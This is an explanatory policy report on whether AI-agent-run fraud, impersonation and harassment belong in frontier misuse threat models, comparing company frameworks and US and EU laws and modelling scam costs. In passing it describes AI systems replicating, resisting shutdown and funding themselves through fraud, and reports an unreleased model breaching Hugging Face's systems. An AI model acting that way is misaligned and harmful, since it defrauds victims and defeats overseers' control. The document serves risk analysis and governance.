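# Whether fraud, scams and harassment run by AI agents belong in frontier misuse threat models

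## What is a frontier misuse threat model, and what would including fraud in one mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A frontier misuse threat model describes who could use one to cause extreme harm, what steps they would take, and which of the model's abilities those steps need. Developers use these threat models to choose the tests they usually run before release to see whether a model could help someone cause such harm. Most threat models cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, while companies have mostly handled fraud, impersonation and harassment under their ordinary usage rules. AI systems can now hold long conversations and act through email, telephones and payment services with little supervision, which raises the question of whether that division still makes sense.

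Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company documents of this kind, which companies call frameworks or policies, in late 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing their own. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. The three most common threat models in these documents are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself.

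### Actor, steps, bottleneck, harm

AI companies borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the industry's general description of the method. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backwards to the points where a model would help cause it. Or they can start from something a model does well and work forwards to possible misuse. The Forum thinks good work combines the two. Analysts draw on forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies, and aim for scenarios detailed enough to test.

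A cyberattack scenario should specify the attacker, the weakness exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum also wants developers to state openly what tools, skills and resources they assume the attack takes, and whether they assume the attacker is a novice or an experienced, well-funded group.

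A frontier misuse threat model has four main parts: an actor, a series of steps, a bottleneck and a resulting harm. The bottleneck is the step at which most people who tried would fail or give up. An AI model that helps only with the easy steps adds very little risk, so a developer who misjudges the bottleneck will probably test the wrong capabilities.

A small group with some science education but no laboratory experience might want to make a known biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum divides such work into stages that include forming the idea, designing the weapon, acquiring materials, producing the weapon and releasing it. If experts judge that novices fail at the hands-on laboratory work, a model that can coach them through it removes that bottleneck, and a single release could cause mass death. Developers have two direct ways to check for this ability, both described in the Forum's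 *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A bottleneck assessment measures whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. A threat simulation gives novices a stand-in for the core sequence of steps, lets some of them use the model, and compares the success rates of those with and without it. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* cautions that even a well-coached group still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

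A criminal group that runs romance baiting (also called pig butchering) builds a victim's trust over weeks of messages, then leads the victim to a fake investment. The group has to find people, start conversations, keep them going, ask for money and then cash out. Cashing out means turning the payment into money the group can keep, through cryptocurrency or through mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders pass stolen money along. The bottleneck is the weeks of conversation, because one worker can keep up only so many at once. A model that can hold those conversations removes that bottleneck. The harm is many separate losses, and cashing out remains an obstacle, much as the laboratory does for the weapon-makers.

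The would-be weapon-makers lack a skill, while the scammers already know how to run a scam and lack only hours, which they can buy by hiring. A model would therefore change who can make a weapon, but its main effect on the scam would be to let an existing group carry out more fraud, though it might also let newcomers in. Existing work leans towards actors who lack skill. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company frameworks for cyber risk focus largely on lower barriers for low-skilled attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing the actor more carefully, but it takes its attributes from analyses of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they may not suit a fraud business with a payroll.

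Still, nothing in the method rules out scams. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) work through the case of phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up passwords, money or access. They separate AI's effects into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and set these against the help AI gives defenders. They propose linking such variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it, so that analysts can update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives. They also criticize company thresholds for cyber risk because these typically aren't grounded in specific threat models, so the established domains may be less far ahead of fraud than their longer history suggests.

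### Thresholds and uplift

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that, once reached, obliges the developer to add safeguards or hold back release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two decisions. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without protections. If it does, the developer asks whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough to proceed. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, an estimated probability of harm, or a particular outcome. Ability has become the usual choice because it indicates danger better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk.

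Most thresholds also depend on counterfactual uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. This measure depends on which tools count as available. In the biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were public. A fixed year keeps the comparison consistent but becomes outdated. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds only a little risk to the last while the total keeps rising. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for scams, because a new model may add a lot to what a fraudster could do with a search engine but rather little to what they could do with last year's chatbot and a room full of staff.

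How much uplift is "significant" remains unsettled, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement. Its 2026 cyber report also leaves open whether developers should worry only about uplift to a single actor who could then mount one very large attack, or also about small amounts of uplift spread across a population of novice attackers. Fraud would nearly always enter a threat model through the second case, as aggregate harm, meaning the total of many separate harms that are each small compared with a catastrophe.

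### Agents, and what a model can do as against what it tends to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, email, telephone or payment service to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents. Agent-run fraud is fraud in which an agent carries out most of the contact with victims. A criminal who has a chatbot edit a letter but handles all contact with victims himself is committing AI-assisted fraud.

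A model's capability is the most it can do when pushed, while its propensity is what it tends to do when asked in the ordinary way, so the two need different tests. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, developers give it hacking tools and may train it further to hack. To measure propensity, they send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. A model might be able to run a scam but refuse nearly every request to do so.

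Weapons thresholds are based on capability because a determined attacker may get around a model's refusals or steal the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, also requires companies to define their risk tiers by capability, though it lets them consider propensity too. Capability is an awkward basis for a fraud threshold, because the ability to keep up a warm, patient conversation over weeks is also what people want from a tutor or a customer service line.

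### Why the first threat models dealt with rare, extreme events

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks most useful for risks with four features: the model makes things worse than existing tools already do; the damage could be severe and large-scale; there is a credible, even if improbable, route to it; and the damage could be immediate or irreversible. The Forum describes this scale as severe harm to many people or economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, where a catastrophic event means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

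Much of the reasoning depends on whether people can learn from failures. A company that sells a faulty product can use complaints to fix the design, and nuclear engineers can estimate risk from how often components have failed before. Nobody can manage engineered pandemics that way, because the first failure might kill thousands of people, and the Forum warns that such events typically give too little warning for developers to react. Developers therefore have to assess the risk in advance, using expert judgement in place of a historical record.

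The other consideration is who else could stop the harm. A biological plot has to get past whoever controls laboratories and dangerous materials, but after that there may be little to stop it before release. A scam usually passes through a telephone company or online platform, then a bank or cryptocurrency exchange. Any of these, or later the police, might interrupt it. How well they do so is an empirical question, but developers treated fraud as a problem others were already handling partly because these checks exist.

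Developers can leave a risk out of a framework and still address it elsewhere. The Forum notes that many developers have broader risk policies, and the frameworks add scrutiny for the worst cases. Other writers on frontier AI consider a wider range of risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, lists deepfake fraud (fraud using realistic synthetic images, audio or video) alongside cyberattacks among the misuses that are growing in number and variety.

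### Fraud, impersonation and harassment

Fraud is deception for gain. Impersonation means posing as a particular person or institution, in text or with a copied voice or face. It is often a step in a fraud, but it can also be used to embarrass or discredit the person copied. Harassment is repeated hostile contact, such as threats, abuse or spreading damaging falsehoods, and the harasser may not want money.

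Fraud, scams and harassment usually reach many targets and do modest damage to each compared with a pandemic, though a victim may lose their life's savings. The need for human labour has traditionally limited these harms, because somebody had to write the messages and answer the replies. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that the expertise and availability of human operators limit hacking attacks, while a fully autonomous system could work on many targets at once without stopping. Of the three harms, harassment fits this pattern least well, since a campaign may put all its labour into one person.

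In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), people who deal with abuse on online platforms said that harmful content of every kind was already arriving faster and in greater volume. They gave scams as an example of something that can be easier and quicker to run with AI than by hand. These accounts do not measure total harm, which is hard to estimate because victims often do not report what happened to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists underreporting and unreliable statistics among the main difficulties for policymakers in this area.

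### What "belonging" can mean

Including fraud in a frontier misuse threat model can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of work from a developer.

Including fraud in a threat model can mean listing it as a risk. The developer then writes scenarios for it, identifies the bottleneck, and tests new models against it. This mostly takes researchers' time and attention. Some of this work already happens as part of cyber evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum includes social engineering, the manipulation of people into compromising their own security, among the skills these evaluations cover, and simulated phishing is one way to test it.

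Including fraud in a threat model can mean setting a release threshold for it. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer must add effective safeguards or withhold the model. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published policies, so such commitments are common for the risks that companies cover. A threshold is also far more disruptive than testing, because a delay affects every legitimate user of the model, and a threshold set at the wrong level could block a harmless release or never block anything.

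Or it can mean monitoring accounts for signs of scams after release, banning the people responsible, and reporting the findings to banks, other developers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a general case for getting timely, usable information to those who can act on it, but focuses on large-scale risks to public safety and critical infrastructure. Fraud reports would need their own list of recipients, with banks near the top.

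Much of the disagreement about fraud comes from confusing reasons to monitor or test for it with reasons to hold back a model. Criminals already use AI in scams, which is a good reason for monitoring and perhaps for testing, but doesn't by itself show that a company should hold back a model. A critic who replies that no scam is nearly as harmful as a pandemic could also be right, since that is an argument against a release threshold and doesn't refute the case for monitoring.

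The options also partly depend on each other. A developer can test a model without setting a release threshold, but it can't apply a threshold without tests. Monitoring can begin before either, and the Frontier Model Forum expects the study of models in use to reveal new risks, which developers can then judge against the four features. But monitoring requires the developer to see what users do. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately, where the developer can't see how it is used, so the developer has to do any investigation or prevention before release.

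## Where do company frameworks and laws place fraud, impersonation and harassment now?

Neither OpenAI nor Google lists fraud, impersonation or harassment as a category in the framework it uses to decide which abilities to test. But both companies, and lawmakers in the EU and California, have written definitions that come close to including these harms. Whether those definitions cover an AI agent that runs scams usually depends on how the drafters count damage, and sometimes on whether a person was supervising the agent.

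### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below that level. It set this threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

An ability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every major release, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

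- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, but without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
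- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

An old crime such as fraud could count as net new under the wording of the fourth criterion if it is committed far more cheaply. The fifth criterion is met if either of its two conditions holds.

OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. The Critical threshold covers routes with no precedent and requires safeguards during development too.

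In OpenAI's framework, a model can reach High in cybersecurity by removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. OpenAI worries that such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing cyberattacks and greatly increasing their number. People who want fraud in the framework make much the same argument about scams. OpenAI evidently does not object in principle to a threat model in which AI only increases the amount of a familiar crime, as long as the total harm could be severe.

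### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, a category that might have covered a good deal of fraud. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the old Critical threshold, which a model would have reached if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Fraud victims do roughly this when they send their savings to a fake investment.

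OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It explained that it already bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, studies how persuasive its models are, and investigates misuse such as influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state legislation for labelling where content comes from. It said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI didn't discuss each of the five criteria, but that statement refers back to the definition of severe harm, so persuasion was probably excluded mainly because it didn't meet the severity threshold.

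Nearly all of this explanation concerns politics. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), again describes the alternatives as rules on political campaigning and lobbying, plus investigations into misuse. OpenAI may well have considered scams when it dropped persuasion, but it gave no public reason that addresses them.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, collected much of the criticism of the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to particular individuals, such as children or people who know little about AI. Her objection is the most relevant to fraud because it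 concerns harm to one person, whereas OpenAI's definition is based on total harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said she would find it troubling if companies lowered the priority of particular risks just as their systems were getting close to posing them.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, found the change reasonable. He thought that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with weapons or hacking. Persuasion can indeed do good. The reporters mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and it would be hard to distinguish that ability from a swindler's by testing persuasive power alone. A test built around scams might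 be less vague, because the harm is more definite than a changed political opinion.

Mowshowitz accepted that many persuasion problems need a response from society, but said OpenAI must still do its part. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of its models, and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. A model's output is weak evidence about its maker's policy, but the suggestion was practical because OpenAI had just created a set of categories for risks that fall short of the five criteria.

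### Where OpenAI adds up small crimes

OpenAI calls these Research Categories. For each, it commits to developing threat models, improving ways to measure the risk, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It lists these risks without setting a threshold for holding back a model's release.

One of them, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, comes close to addressing aggregate harm. It covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm. OpenAI includes models that do this unprompted as well as on instruction. Fraud would be an obvious way for such a model to fund itself, and under this definition OpenAI could count the harm from a hundred thousand thefts together.

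But an ordinary criminal service would seldom meet the rest of the definition. A gang can rent computing power, start new copies of its agent and replace banned accounts, so the agent doesn't need to replicate itself or resist shutdown. The category also excludes harm that depends on abilities OpenAI already tracks elsewhere. OpenAI has therefore accepted that many crimes can add up to a severe harm, but only for a system that can also keep itself running.

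OpenAI includes social engineering in a neighbouring research category, Long-range Autonomy. This is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI treats deceiving people here as a step towards some other harm, so a model that could only deceive people, however well, would not qualify.

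### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document is meant to satisfy both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It sets a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework, covering foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's.

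The lower threshold helps the case for fraud less than one might expect, because it counts only damage from a single incident. Scams that took $20,000 each from 60,000 people would cost $1.2 billion. That total would exceed the threshold if the scams counted as one incident, but each scam would fall far below it if counted separately. OpenAI also has a much higher threshold for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, but that definition has no single-incident clause.

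The newer framework has four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. A romance-baiting operation also strategically distorts its victims' behaviour, but it has little in common with these examples.

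OpenAI treats this category differently from the others. It has defined three tiers of ability for each of the other three, and it estimates how likely and how severe their harms would be. Its approach to manipulation remains "exploratory" and has no tiers. The company believes that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled through system-level safeguards such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. (System-level safeguards are protections outside the model itself, like account checks and bans.)

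This position is coherent, but its success depends on how well monitoring works. Preferring monitoring also doesn't by itself explain why a risk should have no threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already accepts usage monitoring as one of the safeguards that can justify releasing a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities, if the company can catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI could in principle set a threshold for manipulation or fraud abilities and require monitoring as the safeguard.

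Fraud also appears in the newer framework under loss of control, where OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The wording closely follows California's law. The category is an odd fit for scams, though, because an agent that steals on a gang's instructions is entirely under the gang's control. Its tiers describe a model's independence, skill at long tasks and ability to evade oversight, so a model could become much better at defrauding people without moving up a tier.

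### The rewrite OpenAI has promised

OpenAI plans to change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on 18 August 2026, after one unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to bring safeguards together across training and release and to better account for future models and the settings they operate in. The post describes changes to monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of OpenAI's research systems, but does not mention persuasion or fraud.

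OpenAI was still using its existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra*. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework in progress, for documenting the safety of training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers sandboxing and close monitoring inside the company as well as protection against misuse after release. OpenAI has focused on what its models might do during training and testing. A rewrite of the existing framework prompted by those concerns seems unlikely to bring persuasion back, although nothing rules it out.

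### Google's manipulation threshold and tracked levels

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps it. A model reaches this threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when interacting with people, and if one could reasonably expect extra harm "at severe scale" as a result.

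That wording would fit romance baiting fairly well, since the scam works through many interactions and ends in a ruinous decision. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so they might include a decision about one's life savings. It is harder to tell whether the scam would meet "severe scale", because Google doesn't define the term by a number of deaths or dollars. Google does specify that it measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model could count as adding harm even if last year's chatbots were already nearly as useful to scammers. However, when Google decides whether to release the model, it may consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already available.

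Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says research on manipulation is at an early stage. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can build defences, so extremely costly measures to prevent theft of the model would not be worthwhile. OpenAI made a similar point about society's role when it removed persuasion from its framework, whereas Google kept its threshold and used the point to decide how heavily to guard the model.

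Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels. Google's main thresholds, Critical Capability Levels, mark where a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further protections. Tracked levels are lower thresholds, where the harm could be significant but less than severe. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate protections. For misuse risks, these may include monitoring, account moderation and identity checks, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Only critical levels also require a safety case, which is a structured, reviewable argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough.

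Google has set tracked levels for two areas. One covers models that might help attackers with modest resources do significant damage with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, so it has only the bar for severe harm in the category closest to fraud. It may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

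A tracked level for fraud would avoid the claim that scams are as bad as a pandemic. Some of Google's procedure would also suit fraud, because Google considers how often related events have happened and how serious they were when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Police forces and banks have recorded fraud for decades, though incompletely, while no comparable record exists for AI-assisted bioterrorism.

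### Other company frameworks

Meta has gone further than either company. The cybersecurity section of its first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, listed widespread economic damage through scalable, long-form fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome. Meta committed to stopping development of any model that would uniquely enable one of the framework's threat scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk, which, at least on paper, places fraud under the strongest kind of condition.

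Meta required its outcomes to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses almost the same criteria, plus measurability, and acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its list. Yet the two companies reached opposite results on scams within about ten weeks of each other, so the criteria evidently leave a lot of room for judgement, particularly about how to add up losses.

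Other developers have stayed closer to the usual list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set thresholds for weapons and for AI research, kept cyber operations under investigation, and left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic thought the ability was too poorly understood. Microsoft's 2025 framework covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework from the same year did include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

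### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, such a risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Mass fraud can reasonably be described as harm that spreads at scale.

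The code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in April about a draft that changed testing models for disinformation and threats to democracy from a requirement to a voluntary consideration. The final code describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes exchanges over many turns in which people can't reasonably detect the influence.

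OpenAI's framework, which serves as the company's public summary for the code, keeps the phrase about strategic distortion but gives only political and public-opinion campaigns as examples. The code's own wording covers fraud more easily because it mentions deception and personalized targeting, which are the ordinary methods of a scam. But it also refers to large populations, and it is unclear whether an agent that contacts a million people one at a time is targeting a population.

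Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. If a company concluded that agent-run fraud could damage public security or the economy across the EU, it would have to assess that risk, regardless of the examples listed under manipulation. But the company largely makes that judgement itself, at least initially, and if it never identifies fraud as systemic, it has no corresponding duty to test for it.

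### California's law and the single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) comes closer than any other law to naming fraud. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

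The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In the last case, the conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", which under California law means persuading an owner to hand over property by telling a deliberate lie, as scammers do. OpenAI's paraphrase omits "by false pretense", but the statute leaves little doubt that fraud by an unsupervised AI system can count.

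The condition about supervision excludes much of what people fear. If gang members read the conversations, choose the victims and step in at difficult moments, the agent has human oversight, even though the overseers are criminals. An agent that a gang starts and then leaves alone for a month is more likely to meet the condition, although a court might still count setting the targets and collecting the money as meaningful supervision. The law seems to fit a model that steals on its own initiative better than a scam business that has automated its staff's work.

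SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". A campaign is arguably one incident if a single operator launches it with one instruction and the same agent, or a coordinated group of agents, carries it out. By the same reasoning, a cyberattack that hits thousands of companies through one flaw is plausibly a single incident. But each victim of a scam hears a separate lie and makes a separate payment, possibly weeks apart, and the word "single" must exclude some cases. Counting each victim separately seems more natural for romance baiting. The case for counting one incident is stronger for a sudden wave of coordinated impersonation, or for one enormous theft from a company whose staff believe they are talking to their chief executive.

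The statute covers harassment more narrowly. Threats made to obtain money could amount to extortion, but the list doesn't include campaigns meant only to humiliate or frighten someone, or impersonation that leads to no theft.

New York's legislature originally took a broader approach. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. The act covered a model's conduct without meaningful human intervention if that conduct would be a crime under the state's penal law and the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Most fraud and some harassment would qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be closer to California's law. The original text is therefore better evidence of how a legislature could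 count aggregate harm than of what New York now requires.

### Public bodies that include fraud

Government researchers have been more willing than companies to treat fraud as AI misuse. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The government named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes of concern, adding to the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of AI-generated content under malicious use, the same category as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

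A research team can study fraud because it is common and getting easier, without deciding whether a particular scam is severe enough to delay a model's release. But a company with a release threshold has to say how much additional fraud would be too much. The table compares the documents that set, or come close to setting, such a threshold.

| Framework or law | Severity bar | Place of fraud, impersonation and harassment |
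|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No category. Autonomous replication, a research category, adds illegal acts together |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Manipulation examples are about public opinion. Autonomous theft and extortion come under loss of control |
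| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe scale", without a figure | Harmful manipulation could cover some fraud, but has no tracked level |
| Meta, first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Catastrophic outcomes, without a figure | Large-scale fraud and scams are an outcome under cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Systemic risk, without a figure | Manipulation includes deception and personalized targeting. Companies must look for other systemic risks |
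| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident | Theft by false pretense and extortion count if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Harassment alone does not |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, before amendment | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Most fraud and some harassment would count if the model acts without meaningful human intervention |

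## How do AI agents change the cost of running a scam?

AI agents make it far cheaper to talk to scam victims, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, but they have much less effect on the price of the accounts, phone numbers and bank transfers that a scam also needs. The amount of extra fraud depends on which of these costs was holding scammers back.

### The stages of a scam

Most scams go through the same five stages as romance baiting, though the time each stage takes varies widely. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) studied a common version in which a seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers free furniture and asks for $70 to deliver it. The seller builds trust in a few messages, rather than over weeks as in romance baiting.

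| Stage | What a model can do | What the scam needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Write listings, search profiles and sort replies, given a browser | Accounts on the platform |
| First contact | Write and send the opening messages | Accounts or phone numbers that nobody has blocked yet |
| Building trust | Hold the conversation | Photographs, and sometimes a face for a video call |
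| Request for money | Make the request and answer objections | A payment address or, in romance baiting, a fake investment platform |
| Cash-out | Send transfers, given a payment tool | Bank accounts or wallets, and usually people who lend or rent them out |

The middle three stages are mostly conversation, and they take up most of the labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. It reports that 87% of the staff in one operation worked on contact and trust-building. Those workers also screened targets. In the first few chats they had to learn a person's job, family background and investment experience so that the team could decide whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts.

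### When a conversation pays for itself

A scammer's expected profit from one conversation is

*p* × *L* × *k* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the target pays, *L* is the payment, *k* is the share the scammer keeps after cashing out, and *c* is the cost of the conversation. The scammer breaks even when *p* equals *c* / (*L* × *k*).

If a scammer keeps 60% of the $70 delivery fee, or $42, and a human conversation costs $1.50 (half an hour at $3 an hour), the scammer breaks even when 3.6% of targets pay, or about one in 28. In Squire's experiment, language models played both the seller and the buyer in 1,200 conversations for a total of $18.12, which is about 1.5 cents per conversation, or 2.5 cents per simulated payment. At 1.5 cents per conversation, the scammer breaks even when about 0.036% of targets pay, or one in 2,800.

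The same formula gives the minimum a scammer must take from each paying victim to cover the cost of all the conversations. If 1% of targets pay, that minimum is $250 with human labour and $2.50 with a model.

The 1.5 cents is only a rough guide to what a real scam would cost. It includes the buyer's side of the conversation, which a scammer would not pay for, but the simulated buyers usually decided within three or four turns, and real people may ask more questions or disappear for a day. Studies in which models pose as victims, to waste scammers' time or gather intelligence on them, come closer to measuring the cost of long conversations. *Chatterbox*, the system described in *Victim as a Service* (2025), held long chats that moved between platforms and engaged more than 500 scammer accounts. Its language models cost about $2 a day at their busiest. For telephone scams, *Game of Phones*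 (2026) estimates that a model playing the victim costs 10 to 30 cents per interaction. At 30 cents, the furniture scammer would need 0.7% of targets to pay, which is still only a fifth of the figure for a human scammer.

### Why scammers want most people to ignore them

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses similar arithmetic to explain why many email scammers didn't tell a more believable story, which would have drawn more replies. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although "Nigerian scam" was already a familiar phrase.

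Herley argues that scammers tell absurd stories to put off people who would become suspicious before paying. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that somebody has to conduct by hand. Most people who answered a believable email would drop out before paying, and that work would be wasted. Those who reply to an absurd one are unusually likely to pay. The scammer loses some people who would have paid but saves a lot of labour.

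In Herley's model, *G* is the net gain from a target who pays and *C* is the loss on one who doesn't. Approaching everybody is profitable only if the share who would pay exceeds *C* / (*G* + *C*). This is the same break-even point as before, since *G* + *C* equals *L* × *k*. If the share is lower, the scammer has to use whatever clues are available to choose whom to approach.

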